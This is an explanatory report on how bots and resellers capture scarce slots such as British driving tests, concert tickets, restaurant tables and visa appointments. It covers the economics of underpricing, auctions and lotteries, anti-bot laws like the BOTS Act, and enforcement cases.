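# Bots and AI agents competing for tickets, reservations, homes and jobs

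## Scarce slots and the ways they are given out

Demand often exceeds supply for concert seats, restaurant tables, visa appointments, rented flats and job vacancies. Much of the competition for them now happens online, where some people use software to get ahead. The practical driving test in Great Britain is a convenient first example because its booking rules are simple and public auditors have looked closely at how they work.

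The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, releases another week of appointments every Monday at 6am, 24 weeks ahead. Learners who want an earlier date have to find one that somebody else has given up. According to DVSA's guidance page *Driving test appointments*, these dates can appear at any time, most test centres keep no waiting list, and the agency sends no notifications. Learners therefore have to keep checking the website, which temporarily locks them out if they check too often.

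A computer program is much better than a person at finding scarce driving test slots. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, describes two sorts of business that grew up around the shortage in its *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). Cancellation checkers watch the booking site for a paying learner and try to get a suitable date as soon as one appears. Resellers booked dates in bulk using real learners' licence numbers, then moved the bookings into their customers' names. The standard weekday fee is £62, but some learners reported paying up to £500. Of the 21,656 people who answered a call for evidence from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) in December 2024, 31 per cent said they had used a reseller, though people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer. Web requests passing through the site's bot protection rose from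 about 10 million a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day a year later. By comparison, DVSA conducted 1.83 million tests in the whole of 2024-25.

The government has since tightened the rules. It is now illegal to book a car test for someone else, according to the official page *Book driving test*. Since 9 June 2026, learners can move a test only to the three centres nearest the original booking, as Jervis reported in *New driving test changes arrive to battle the backlog*. The changes also ended the useful practice of instructors swapping dates among their own pupils so that the readiest went first.

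Early results are mixed. According to DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026), the number of centres showing the full 24-week wait fell from 182 at the end of March to 143 in late July. Over the same period, the median time between booking a test and taking it rose from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks. DVSA had expected this rise because the unofficial ways of finding an earlier date were closing. The median wait for learners tested in October was 10.3 weeks.

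### Terms

A driving test appointment is a rival good, meaning that when one person uses it, nobody else can. A slot is one unit of a rival good in fixed supply, such as a seat, table, appointment, tenancy or job.

A bot is a program that repeats fixed steps on a website, such as refreshing a page until a slot appears and then booking it. An AI agent carries out a task for a user and chooses its own steps. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A reseller, also called a scalper, tout or broker, is someone who acquires slots to sell them on.

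Bots and resellers often appear together, but either can exist without the other. A learner who pays a cancellation checker uses a bot to book a driving test she means to take herself. Resellers are far older than computers. *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets* (Bhave and Budish, 2017) describes Charles Dickens's 1868 reading of *A Christmas Carol* in New York, for which $2 tickets sold out in half a day and reportedly resold for as much as $20. Someone is said to have paid a boy $30 in gold for a good place in the line.

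### Why the price is low

Reselling is profitable only if the slot was first sold for less than someone else will pay. Performers often set ticket prices below the textbook level, at which the number of buyers would match the number of seats. Tickets for Miley Cyrus's 2007-08 tour had a face value of at most $64, sold out in about twelve minutes, and then appeared on resale sites, in some cases for more than $2,000.

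Economists have offered several explanations for low ticket prices. People may enjoy an event more when many others want to get in, so a visibly full house is part of what the seller offers. A performer may also charge less because loyal fans will buy records and merchandise for years, or may simply want to do those fans a favour. Bhave and Budish accept that such motives could explain a low price, but they are puzzled that performers then leave resellers free to collect the difference between that price and the resale price.

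Scarce slots are not always sold to the highest bidder, partly because buyers resent it. *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) describes a telephone survey of 191 adults in the Vancouver area. They were asked how a football team should sell its few remaining tickets to an unexpectedly popular game: by auction, by lottery or by queue. The queue was rated fairest by 68 per cent of respondents, the lottery by 28 per cent and the auction by 4 per cent. Three-quarters rated the auction least fair. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler note that economists, judging by efficiency, would rank the three methods in the opposite order. The survey used a modest sample from one city and asked about one hypothetical game, but the margins were large.

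For public services, the low price is deliberate policy. *Allocation of online appointments* (2021), a brief from the French policy institute IPP, gives the usual reason, which is that authorities offer free appointments for passports or residence papers so that everyone has equal access. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about visa interviews but does not claim that equal access requires a price of zero. Some countries sell a faster visa service. The British driving test also has a fee, but it has not changed since 2009 and is about £24 less than the roughly £86 it costs to provide a test.

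A fee does not keep resellers away if it cannot rise with demand. Chinese hospitals charge fixed prices for registration tickets to see a doctor, and Hakimov and colleagues cite reports of resellers getting up to 50 times face value.

### Four rules for sharing them out

If price does not determine who gets a slot, some other rule has to, and the range of possible rules is fairly wide. Large Chinese cities limit new car licences to reduce traffic and pollution. Some auction the licences, while others allocate them by lottery.

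Under first come, first served, each slot goes to whoever asks for it earliest. Most booking sites work this way, and people seem to like the rule because waiting shows how much someone wants the slot. In six studies described by UCLA Anderson Review, participants thought scarce goods should go to those who want or need them most, and they took a long wait in line as good evidence of wanting. But a bot's owner can be asleep when booking opens, so the order of arrival reflects little besides whose software is faster. Hiding the release time does not help, and Hakimov and colleagues argue that it can make matters worse, because a program, unlike a person, can watch a page all day.

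In a batch lottery, the seller collects requests over a period, perhaps a day, and then draws the winners at random, so being fast gives no advantage. Wimbledon and the football World Cup final have used random draws for tickets, and the musical *Hamilton* sold 46 seats a night at $10 to lottery winners, who could not resell them. Submitting more entries still improves the odds, and software can file thousands under invented names, so a lottery needs some way of tying each entry to a real person who will turn up. Hakimov and colleagues find that resellers have little to gain when entries are tied to real people in this way.

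In an auction, the slot goes to the highest bidder. Ticketmaster, the largest seller of event tickets, began auctioning some of its best seats in 2003. Bhave and Budish compared auction prices from 22 concert tours in 2007 with eBay resale prices for the same concert, section and row. The average auction price was $274, and resale prices were on average within about $6 of that. A buyer who paid face value, which averaged $145, could have resold the same tickets at a mean profit of $136. The auctions therefore shifted most of the reseller's margin to the performer, although tickets resold more than a month before the concert still earned about $41 each.

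Bots have less of an advantage in an auction because they cannot increase their owner's budget, but bidding skill still matters. Winners in Ticketmaster's auctions paid what they had bid. Inexperienced bidders sometimes overbid badly, while the most experienced 1 per cent made about $19 a ticket on resale. Software that bids well might close or widen that gap, depending on who has it.

The auctions worked but later died out. When Bhave and Budish checked the arena and stadium concerts that Ticketmaster was selling in five large American cities in July 2017, they found no auctions. They suspect that buyers prefer the convenience of a posted price and find ticket auctions distasteful. By then Ticketmaster had also built its own resale business, with fees of 20 to 25 per cent of the full resale price. *Market design and live events* (2023), the American Economic Association's interview with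 Budish, makes the point that fans had no strong reason to regret the loss of auctions. They pay roughly the market price whether they buy at auction or from a reseller, and the difference is in who receives the money.

The remaining rule is selection by merit or need, in which schools, employers and landlords choose among applicants. Applicants can exploit this rule by improving their applications, or at least by making them look better. Selectors rely on signals, which are actions that indicate ability or interest because they are hard to imitate. A careful letter about a particular job used to be one. The American Marketing Association's *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services* (2021) notes that sorting by merit becomes infeasible when candidates' qualifications are too alike, which has led some experts to call for lotteries in elite university admissions. Software that polishes every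 application to the same standard could bring selectors closer to that point, even if the applicants themselves differ as much as before.

### Races and floods

Automation therefore causes two different kinds of trouble. The first is a speed race, in which the seller accepts the earliest request without having to judge between them. This mostly harms people with slower tools and the booking site, which has to handle constant requests from bots checking for openings.

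The other is the application flood, a large rise in requests because making one now takes almost no effort. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one post each. If everyone applies for 5 posts, each employer has an average of 50 applications to read. If software lets everyone apply for 50 posts, the average rises to 500, although the number of jobs and job-seekers hasn't changed. Congestion is the loss that arises when requests exceed what a selector or booking system can process, and being quick does not relieve it. An employer who responds by reading only the first 50 applications turns the flood into a speed race, because later applications are not considered.

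### One hundred seats, a thousand people

A hall sells 100 seats at a set price, first come, first served, and 1,000 people want one each. If they are all equally keen and quick, each has a 10 per cent chance of getting a seat.

Now 50 of them get a bot that always beats a human to the booking page. Those 50 are certain of a seat, while the other 950 compete for the remaining 50 seats, so their chance drops to about 5.3 per cent. If *b* people have the bot and *b* is no more than 100, everybody else has a chance of (100 − *b*)/(1,000 − *b*). If *b* is more than 100, people without the bot get nothing, and its owners compete with one another, each with a chance of 100/*b*.

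| People with the bot | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 500 | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | – |

When all 1,000 people have the same bot, each person's chance of a seat is back to 10 per cent. At $5 a bot, they have spent $5,000 between them, and the hall still has 100 seats. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means putting effort into capturing a gain without creating one. It is hard to stop because anyone who gives up the bot while the other 999 keep theirs has no chance of a seat.

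A lottery with no identity check fails in almost the same way. If the 50 each enter 20 times under different names while the other 950 enter once, the draw has 1,950 entries. An honest entrant's chance is then about 5.1 per cent, and the 50 can expect roughly one seat each.

The example is crude. Real people differ in how much they want the seat, and a bot that saves its owner from booking early in the morning is useful even if the owner's odds of getting a seat don't change. A reseller's bot will also take far more than one seat unless the seller enforces a purchase limit, a cap on how many slots one buyer may take.

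### Positional goods

The best-known account of contests that leave everyone where they started is *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch. He compared them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and no one sees any better. Hirsch called the things people compete for in this way positional goods, and he included both goods that are scarce in an absolute sense and goods that crowding spoils. Later writers mostly use the term more narrowly, for a good whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what other people have. A degree that puts its holder ahead of other job applicants is positional in this narrower sense, because it gives no advantage once every applicant has one.

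Adding slots relieves some kinds of scarcity but not others. More driving test slots would help, because a learner who passes loses almost nothing when others pass too. DVSA wants a net 400 more examiners, but by September 2025 it had added only 83 in four and a half years. A band can likewise play a second night, but it can't put everyone in the front row, and a firm can't promote everyone above their colleagues. Many slots combine something that more supply can provide with something it can't. A job, for example, brings a wage, which buys the same groceries whatever the neighbours earn, and it may also bring a rank above other people, which extra vacancies can't give everyone.

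## Ticket bots and the first laws against them, to 2021

Before ticket sales moved online, a reseller who wanted the best seats needed people in the line. A 1999 report by New York's attorney general described "diggers", groups who pushed and intimidated their way to the front, and scalpers who sold tickets outside the venue. Bhave and Budish, who recount this history, note that the work was local and labour-intensive. Software then let one office buy seats for events all over the country and resell them on sites such as eBay and StubHub. Resale accounted for about 5 per cent of tickets in the summer of 2004 and, by Ticketmaster's estimate, 20 per cent in 2011. The two figures come from different methods, so the growth rate is rough. Ticketmaster believes that resellers got as many as 90 per cent of the tickets for a few events.

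### What a ticket bot does

A ticket bot monitors a sale and requests seats the moment they appear. It also uses many identities, because sellers limit how many tickets each customer may buy and resellers want far more.

Its third, less familiar function is holding seats during checkout. When a buyer picks a seat, the ticketing site reserves it for a short time while the buyer pays. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Concert Specials, Inc* (2021), a complaint against a New York reseller, describes programs that reserved every seat that met the reseller's criteria, after which the reseller chose which to buy. Until the reservations ran out, nobody else could buy any of those seats, including the ones the reseller didn't want.

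Sellers have defended themselves with purchase limits, checks for many orders coming from one place, and CAPTCHAs, tests in which visitors retype distorted letters to show that they are human.

### Wiseguy Tickets

The first big American prosecution began in March 2010, when federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged four men connected with Wiseguy Tickets. According to their announcement, *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster, Tickets.com* (2010), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, the scheme obtained more than 1.5 million tickets and made more than $25 million in profit. The profit was only about $17 a ticket because Wiseguy was a wholesaler. It sold to ticket brokers at a percentage above face value, and the brokers charged the public much more.

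According to the indictment, the company worked with programmers in Bulgaria to build a network of computers that posed as individual customers and passed the CAPTCHA tests faster than a person could. It also used shell companies, hundreds of fake internet domains and thousands of email addresses. In internal reports, employees described their results as "straight domination". For a Bruce Springsteen concert at Giants Stadium in July 2008, Wiseguy got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale, which were the closest to the stage.

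The prosecutors relied on general laws against wire fraud and unauthorised access to computers. Each wire fraud count carried up to 20 years in prison, but Pollstar's *Wiseguys Get Probation* reported that the owners, Kenneth Lowson and Kristofer Kirsch, were each sentenced in June 2011 to two years' probation and 300 hours of community service, and that Lowson had to forfeit $1.2 million. Judge Katharine Hayden explained, "I cannot get away from the fact that we are talking about e-commerce." She also thought none of the defendants still believed such business practices were safe.

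Some observers thought the government should not have brought the case. The newspaper columnist Paul Mulshine asked why Wiseguy was indicted while Ticketmaster, which owned the resale site TicketsNow, lost a competitor. Pollstar's *A Crime Defined* (2010) quotes the economist Stephen Happel calling the prosecution "a modern-day witch hunt". Mulshine had a point about prices, since fans pay a mark-up whichever company resells the ticket, but the charges concerned how Wiseguy had obtained the tickets, which included lying to the sellers about who was buying.

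### New York's "fixed game"

In January 2016 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, published the results of a three-year investigation, titled *Why Can't New Yorkers Get Tickets?* In its best-known example, one broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert at Madison Square Garden within a minute of the sale opening in December 2014, despite a limit of four per customer. By the end of the day, that broker and others had about 15,000 tickets to the band's North American shows, according to the ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events*. Resellers also asked high prices for free tickets to see Pope Francis in Central Park.

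Brokers resold tickets at an average of 49 per cent above face value, and sometimes at more than ten times face value, according to an Associated Press report carried by Global News. Bhave and Budish's figures imply an average gain of 94 per cent for buyers who got seats at face value on the tours they studied, but those were among the best seats, which tend to be the most underpriced.

The investigators also found that bots were only part of the reason fans could not get tickets. Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016) reported that, on average, only about 46 per cent of tickets were reserved for the general public. Another 38 per cent went to presales and 16 per cent to people in the industry. The Music Network's *NY attorney general charges widespread abuses in ticketing industry* (2016) explained that presales are open to holders of certain credit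 cards or members of fan clubs, so many of those tickets did reach fans. But even without bots, fans who had no such card or membership could compete for fewer than half the tickets.

New York already had a state law against ticket bots (NorCal Public Media). In April 2016 Schneiderman announced settlements with six ticket sellers, who agreed to pay $2.7 million and stop using bots. One of them, Just In Time Tickets (Morris, 2016), also appeared in the first federal cases five years later.

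### The BOTS Act of 2016

The *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, usually called the BOTS Act, became U.S. law on 14 December 2016 and contains two prohibitions.

The first prohibition makes it unlawful to circumvent a security measure, access control or other technological control that a ticket seller's website uses to enforce posted purchase limits or protect posted rules on the order in which people buy. The second makes it unlawful to sell a ticket obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known how the ticket was acquired. A broker who sells such tickets can therefore be liable even if someone else ran the software.

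The law exempts people who create or use software to investigate violations, enforce the law or defend a case under it, or research computer security.

The Act covers concerts, plays, sporting events and similar shows in venues that hold more than 200 people. The event must be open to the general public and have some connection with interstate commerce, for which its advertising can be enough. The definition of a ticket includes the right to buy a future ticket as well as the right to enter. The Act does not cover restaurant reservations or public appointments.

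Public authorities enforce the Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice and seek civil penalties. A state's attorney general can sue in federal court on behalf of residents, for damages or an order to stop, but normally has to give the FTC ten days' notice. If the FTC has already sued someone, a state attorney general can't sue the same defendant over the same violation until the federal case ends. Other state consumer-protection officers can also sue if their state authorises them. Fans can't sue because the Act gives them no private right of action, as the law firm Kelley Drye points out in its note *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*.

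Despite its name, the Act concentrates on the circumvention of sellers' controls and does not forbid automation. The word "software" appears only in the exception for investigators and researchers. The House of Representatives had passed a different version, the U.S. Congress' *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), which was directed at the sale and use of circumvention software. Under the enacted text, someone who gets past a seller's account checks by hand to exceed a four-ticket limit could break the law, while a program that fills in the payment form for a fan buying two tickets does not break it as long as the program defeats no control.

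Many cases are less clear. If a site uses a CAPTCHA to keep all programs out of its queue, and that test protects the posted order of purchase, software that gets past it would seem to violate the Act even when it buys a single seat for its owner's own use. Courts began to decide how broadly this wording applies only after 2021.

The Act protects the limits that sellers choose to post but does not require them to post any. It does not regulate the resale price of tickets that people bought honestly. It also does not make sellers disclose how many seats go on public sale, even though New York's investigators had found that more than half of seats were not sold that way.

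Britain's Parliament passed a similar law in 2017 against using bots to get around ticket purchase limits, as Pearson's *Examples of rent seeking in economic theory* notes, and the offence took effect in 2018. The offence is again getting around the limit, so it does not cover using a bot to buy tickets within it.

### The first federal cases

The federal government first used the BOTS Act in January 2021, four years after it became law, when the Justice Department and the FTC announced settlements with three resellers that shared a business address in Great Neck, New York. The complaints cover purchases from Ticketmaster since January 2017. In addition to the Concert Specials complaint, the Department of Justice filed *United States of America v. Just in Time Tickets, Inc* (2021) and *United States of America v. Cartisim Corporation* (2021). The department's *Justice Department and FTC Announce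 First Enforcement Actions* reports the penalties.

| Company | Tickets bought (at least) | Resale revenue (at least) | Penalty assessed | Sum to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert Specials | 82,925 | $13.7 million | $16.0 million | $1.57 million |
| Just In Time Tickets | 48,451 | $8.6 million | $11.2 million | $1.64 million |
| Cartisim | 24,478 | $3.8 million | $4.4 million | $0.50 million |
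| Total | 155,854 | $26.1 million | $31.6 million | $3.71 million |

The orders suspended most of the penalties on condition that the defendants paid the smaller sums and met other terms. They did so because the defendants could not pay the full amounts, according to *FTC brings first-ever cases under the BOTS Act*, a notice from ICPEN, an international network of consumer-protection agencies. The companies also had to stop using bots to get around access controls, keep records and report to the government on their compliance.

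Concert Specials allegedly made more than 34,513 purchases through more than 700 Ticketmaster accounts, most of them in the names of friends, relatives or invented people. The alleged purchases averaged about 2.4 tickets each, roughly what a couple might buy, so a limit on the size of each order would have blocked very few of them. Ticketmaster's limits could work only if it could tell that the hundreds of accounts belonged to one business.

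It is hard to say how much the settlements hurt the three companies. The $3.71 million was about 14 per cent of their resale revenue, but that revenue also had to cover the cost of the tickets. If their mark-up matched the 49 per cent average from the New York report, they would have made roughly $8.6 million before fees and other costs, and the settlements would have taken a little over two-fifths of that.

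All three companies had already signed undertakings with New York's attorney general in 2016, promising not to use bots to bypass security measures, though two of the promises covered only events in New York. The federal complaints allege that all three were using bots again by January 2017, and describe the defendants as "recidivists". The cases settled, so the claims never went to trial. If the claims are accurate, the 2016 undertakings changed the companies' behaviour for less than a year, if at all.

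### The price gap behind the bots

Many economists would say these laws deal with a symptom. In the American Economic Association interview, Budish gives the example of a ticket with a $50 face value that would resell for $200. Whoever buys it first can make $150 by reselling it, and that profit pays for the bots.

A reseller's profit on a ticket is the resale price minus the face value, the resale site's fee and the cost of getting the ticket. If a $50 ticket sells for $200 and the site takes 20 per cent, the reseller has $110 left before the cost of getting it. Anti-bot laws are meant to raise that cost, by forcing resellers to spend more on evasion or by adding the risk of a fine. The 2021 settlements came to about $24 for each ticket bought. A reseller who paid that on every ticket would still have $86 of the $110, and most resellers could expect not to be caught. The suspended penalties,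 at about $203 a ticket, would have taken more than the full $110 if the companies had been able to pay them.

Bhave and Budish argue that the way tickets are first sold matters even if the keenest buyers end up with the seats after resale. It affects more than who gets the money, because rent-seeking uses up real resources, such as the wages of people who solve CAPTCHAs for resellers.

### How much resale helps and how much it wastes

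*Ticket Resale* (Sorensen and Leslie, 2007) matched Ticketmaster's sales records for several hundred rock concerts in the summer of 2004 with resales on eBay and StubHub.

The records can't show what would have happened without resale, so Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, built a model in which fans and brokers decide whether to buy at the original price, knowing roughly what the ticket might resell for. Getting an underpriced ticket takes effort, such as being ready when the sale opens, and the prospect of resale makes that effort more worthwhile. Fitting the model to the data let them estimate how resale affected the total value that audiences got from the seats.

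Resale raised the value of seats to their occupants by 5 per cent on average, because tickets moved from people who cared less to people who would pay more. But *Resale and Rent-Seeking* estimates that extra effort in the first sale used up a third of the gain. For seats worth $100,000 to their occupants without resale, trading would add $5,000, and the extra effort would use up about $1,700 of that. An earlier version of the paper, Leslie and Sorensen's *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale*, put the loss at half, counting the costs of the resale transactions as well.

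So resale did slightly more good than harm on this measure. The measure is open to dispute because it judges how much people value a seat by what they will pay, so a rich person with a mild interest in the band can count for more than a devoted fan with little money. The data are also old, from a time when resale was a small part of the market. Later growth in bots could have increased both the gain and the waste, so the one-third share may no longer hold.

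### Ticketmaster's auctions

Raising the price to what buyers will pay removes the gap. Ticketmaster began auctioning tickets in 2003 to do this, and its chief executive said at the time that "the tickets are worth what they're worth."

Each bidder named an amount per ticket. The highest bidder got the best seats, the next highest got the next best, and everyone paid their own bid. Suppose three couples bid $400, $300 and $250 a ticket for pairs in the first, second and third rows. The first couple pays $400, although $301 would have won the same seats. A shrewd bidder therefore offers less than the seats are worth to her and tries to guess what others will bid, which helps explain the expensive mistakes beginners made. Google's auctions for ad positions use a similar ranking but charge each winner the next-highest bid. Ticketmaster thought paying one's own bid was easier to explain to customers.

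Bhave and Budish first show that, if bidders behave as their model assumes, the design gives the best seats to the people who value them most. Any reseller can take part, but competition among resellers drives their expected profit to zero.

Bhave and Budish then checked this against 576 concerts from 2007. For each auctioned ticket, they knew the fixed price Ticketmaster would otherwise have charged, because comparable seats at the same concert sold at that price. The auctions nearly eliminated the resale profit. Auction prices also reflected the differences between seats much better than face values did, accounting for about 66 per cent of the variation in resale values, compared with 24 per cent. In the published version of their paper, they conclude that the auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue from these tickets.

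This is strong evidence that an auction can remove the profit from reselling. It is weaker evidence about auctioning every seat in an arena, because performers chose whether to use the auctions and offered only a small number of good seats at each concert.

### Why performers keep prices low

People usually defend low prices on grounds of fairness and loyalty. Budish himself describes an emotional bond between artist and fan, and a performer who depends on goodwill has reason to avoid a method that respondents in the Vancouver survey thought so unfair.

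Auctions would keep out poorer fans as well as resellers. Someone with $60 to spend has a chance of a seat at $50 but can't afford one at $200. In Budish's example, an auction leaves a fan who would have been lucky enough to get a $50 ticket worse off, while one who would have bought from a reseller saves some fees.

This defence is stronger when more of the cheap tickets reach fans. If resellers take a fifth of the tickets, most buyers still get the low price, and an auction would take it away from four fans for every reseller it stopped. If resellers take 90 per cent, almost nobody gets the discount the performer meant to give. A single policy for all concerts is therefore hard to justify on these grounds. Charging the market price would cost ordinary fans least at the shows where bots buy the largest share of tickets.

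Budish accepts that a performer may sincerely want to charge less. He thinks such a performer should be able to prevent resale, for example by putting names on tickets as airlines do. *Hamilton* did this on a small scale with its $10 lottery seats, and its creator, Lin-Manuel Miranda, campaigned for changes to state laws on ticket brokers. Resale businesses have opposed such restrictions. eBay and StubHub helped fund the Fan Freedom Project, a lobbying group for the right to resell.

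NBER's *Performance Ticket Auctions* (2017) concludes that the auctions curbed speculation but failed to catch on. Buyers disliked bidding and found posted prices convenient, but the incentives of performers and Ticketmaster, who could have kept the auctions going, probably mattered too. Performers decided whether to hold an auction, and they risked being blamed if a ticket sold for $200, whereas fans could blame the reseller if a ticket with a $50 face value was resold at that price. Ticketmaster had bought TicketsNow in 2008, and by 2015 its resale business handled $1.2 billion of tickets a year. It earned fees on those sales, many of which happened only because the original price was too low.

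## Restaurant tables and public appointments: fast booking, resale and the lottery remedy

Reserving a restaurant table usually costs nothing, so a reseller risks much less than a ticket broker, who has to pay face value for a seat before reselling it. In 2014 several small American services began using restaurants' booking sites to find or resell tables. Some, such as RezHound, watched OpenTable for cancellations and alerted diners who wanted a particular restaurant. ReservationHop, in San Francisco, booked tables at popular places under invented names and sold the bookings for a few dollars each.

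Jonas Frey started Appointment Trader, an open marketplace for bookings, in 2021. Sellers list them, buyers can make offers, and the site takes a commission. Some sellers run bots, while others call the restaurant or use their connections.

### What restaurants lose

In the usual method, as Hakimov and colleagues describe it, the reseller books under a false name and tells the paying customer which name to give at the door. The restaurant often gets none of the fee and risks a no-show. Suppose a reseller books ten tables for a Saturday night, sells four at $100 each and abandons the rest. He makes $400 before commission, and the restaurant has six empty tables on a night when it turned other diners away.

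False contact details make this worse. When a restaurant asks the diner to confirm, its message reaches the reseller or nobody, so the restaurant learns too late that the table is free. It also can't ask about allergies or recognise a regular customer.

The resale sites answer that good tables were never equally open to everyone. Restaurants keep some for regulars and friends, and a visitor with no connections may prefer paying $100 to having no chance. Frey has also said that his site restricts sellers who leave too many bookings unsold. The first point is partly fair, but most of the tables that bots take could have been booked for free by anyone who got there in time. Restricting careless sellers reduces the number of empty tables, but the restaurant still has no say in the resale.

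### New York's reservation law

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act bars third-party reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000, and violations accrue daily for each restaurant, so a site that listed 50 restaurants without permission for 30 days could owe $1.5 million. Florida and Illinois passed similar laws in 2025.

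The federal BOTS Act protects a ticket seller's technical controls, whereas the New York law regulates the marketplace where reservations are sold. The New York law doesn't forbid bots, so it doesn't affect a diner who uses one to book her own table. It also lets restaurants approve resale. Some might, because a restaurant may not mind how customers get its tables and may even like customers who will pay the most, as Hakimov and colleagues point out.

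There is little public evidence on what the law has achieved. Fewer listings on the big sites would not prove that it worked, because sellers can move to private messages, which are harder to police. A better measure would be the number of no-shows at popular restaurants before and after February 2025.

### How a free appointment gets sold

Public offices have less reason than restaurants to tolerate resale, since they give appointments away so that income won't decide who gets one. In the best-studied case, described in the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), German consulates in the Middle East noticed after the start of the Syrian civil war that visa interviews vanished from the booking site almost as soon as they appeared. Many of the people who had supposedly booked them never came. Resellers were charging up to $500 for an appointment in Beirut, Tehran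 or Shanghai.

An identity check at the door does not prevent this. IPP explains that most booking systems can detect when the same identity has booked twice but not whether an identity is real. When new appointments open, the reseller's program books them all under invented names. A client then pays the reseller and gives him her real details. He cancels one of the false bookings, and when the appointment reappears on the public site, his program books it in her name before anyone else can react. Her passport therefore matches the booking when she arrives.

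The German Foreign Office tried waiting a while before putting cancelled appointments back online. This didn't help much, because resellers knew the appointments would reappear and their programs could wait for them. The Foreign Office also added appointments, hired private firms to handle them and allocated some by email, but Hakimov and colleagues found resellers still active in 2019.

The law has often done little to stop the resale of appointments. In Kosovo, travel agencies openly sold German visa appointments, and the German ambassador told Prishtina Insight that the embassy couldn't act because the agencies were doing nothing illegal (*German Embassy visa appointments sold through travel agencies*, 2016). California banned the resale of driver's licence appointments in 2019, but according to IPP, resellers carried on by claiming to sell a service to drivers.

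Berlin's immigration office eventually stopped using open online booking. IamExpat reported that people seeking appointments at German immigration offices had received private offers of one for €40 to €100. A Berlin official told The Local that bots had blocked many appointments every day and that about 10 per cent of all appointments expired unused. Applicants now fill in a contact form and upload their documents, which ends the competition to book first but gives staff more to read. The official said that people keep their appointments more reliably under the new system, but he gave no figure.

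### British driving tests since May 2026

Great Britain has tried to tie each driving test to a named learner while still releasing tests first come, first served. A ban on booking a car test for someone else took effect on 12 May 2026 and covers instructors as well as cancellation finders. By contrast, changing, swapping or cancelling someone else's test breaches only the terms of the booking service, according to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026).

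Learners have to declare that they are the person taking the test, either by ticking a box online or by agreeing aloud on the telephone, according to DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*. In the same bulletin, DVSA withdrew instructors' access to the business booking system for car tests. Resellers had offered instructors up to £250 a month for their login details, according to a BBC investigation summarised in The Tab's *Calling all learners! Driving test booking changes today* (2026).

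Learners have also been limited to two changes per booking since 31 March. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) confirms that a learner who has used both can cancel, book again and get two more. DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* adds that cancelling at least ten full working days before the test brings a full refund. An ordinary learner who cancels loses her date and has to compete for another, so the limit still constrains her, but someone with fast software risks much less by cancelling.

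The latest change, the June limit to the three nearest centres, targeted ordinary learners as much as resellers. One London instructor told the BBC, in a story carried by MyJoyOnline's *UK*, that people had been booking tests in Scotland to get a date, then moving them to London when a place came up.

DVSA's figures suggest that unsold bookings waste a fairly small share of tests. Learners or resellers booked 1,998,608 tests in the year before the June change, and nobody turned up for 64,500 of them, or 3.2 per cent. The previous year's figure was about 52,000. Some of the no-shows were bookings that resellers couldn't sell, but others must have been learners who were ill or forgot. Without resellers, therefore, at most about 3 per cent more tests would have gone ahead. Resale has a larger effect on who gets a test and what they pay.

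The shortage itself was much bigger. LBC's *Clampdown on bots buying driving tests as Ministers seek to stop touts* reports AA Driving School figures that put the average wait at 22.4 weeks in early April 2026, compared with five weeks in February 2020. By October it had fallen below 20 weeks, according to Jervis's *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks*. Examiners had conducted about 2.16 million tests over the past year, 18 per cent more than in 2024-25. The extra tests would have shortened the wait under almost any booking rule, so the fall alone doesn't show that the new rules worked.

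Learner drivers continue to compete for new test dates. One learner in west London told the BBC that she got up at 5.30 every Monday and still found herself in a queue of thousands.

### A model of the reseller

Hakimov, Heller, Kübler and Kurino built a model to find which booking rule would put resellers out of business. They published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, after the German Foreign Office asked them for advice.

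An office has *m* appointments to give away, and *n* people want one each. Each person knows what an appointment is worth to her, and nobody else does. These values come independently from a known range. A single reseller, who has no use for an appointment himself, must pay a fixed cost *c* for software and staff to enter the market.

The order of events is as follows:

1. Everyone learns the booking rule, the number of appointments and the number of people who want one.
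2. The reseller decides whether to enter and, if he does, announces a price *p*.
3. Each person either agrees to buy from him or applies directly. She can't do both, and she pays him only if he gets her an appointment.
4. The reseller sees how many customers he has and decides how many applications to make, using their names and as many false ones as he likes.
5. The office allocates the appointments.

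Under first come, first served, the model lets the reseller book before anyone else and put his customers' names on whatever he has booked. This stands in for cancelling and rebooking. His best plan is to take all *m* appointments however many customers he has, since extra bookings cost him nothing and leave direct applicants with no chance. Anyone who values an appointment at more than *p* therefore buys from him, and everyone else goes without. If *K* is the number of people whose value exceeds *p*, he expects to earn

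*p* × (the average of the smaller of *K* and *m*) − *c*.

He picks the price that makes this as large as possible and enters if the result is not negative.

The experiment described below had five people, four appointments, values spread evenly between 50 and 100 points, and an entry cost of 150. The formula then gives:

| Price | Expected sales | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.00 | 50.0 |
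| 55 | 3.91 | 65.0 |
| 60 | 3.67 | 70.3 |
| 65 | 3.33 | 66.6 |
| 70 | 2.92 | 54.6 |

The best price is 60. At that price, an appointment sometimes goes unused because too few people will pay, even though five people want the four places.

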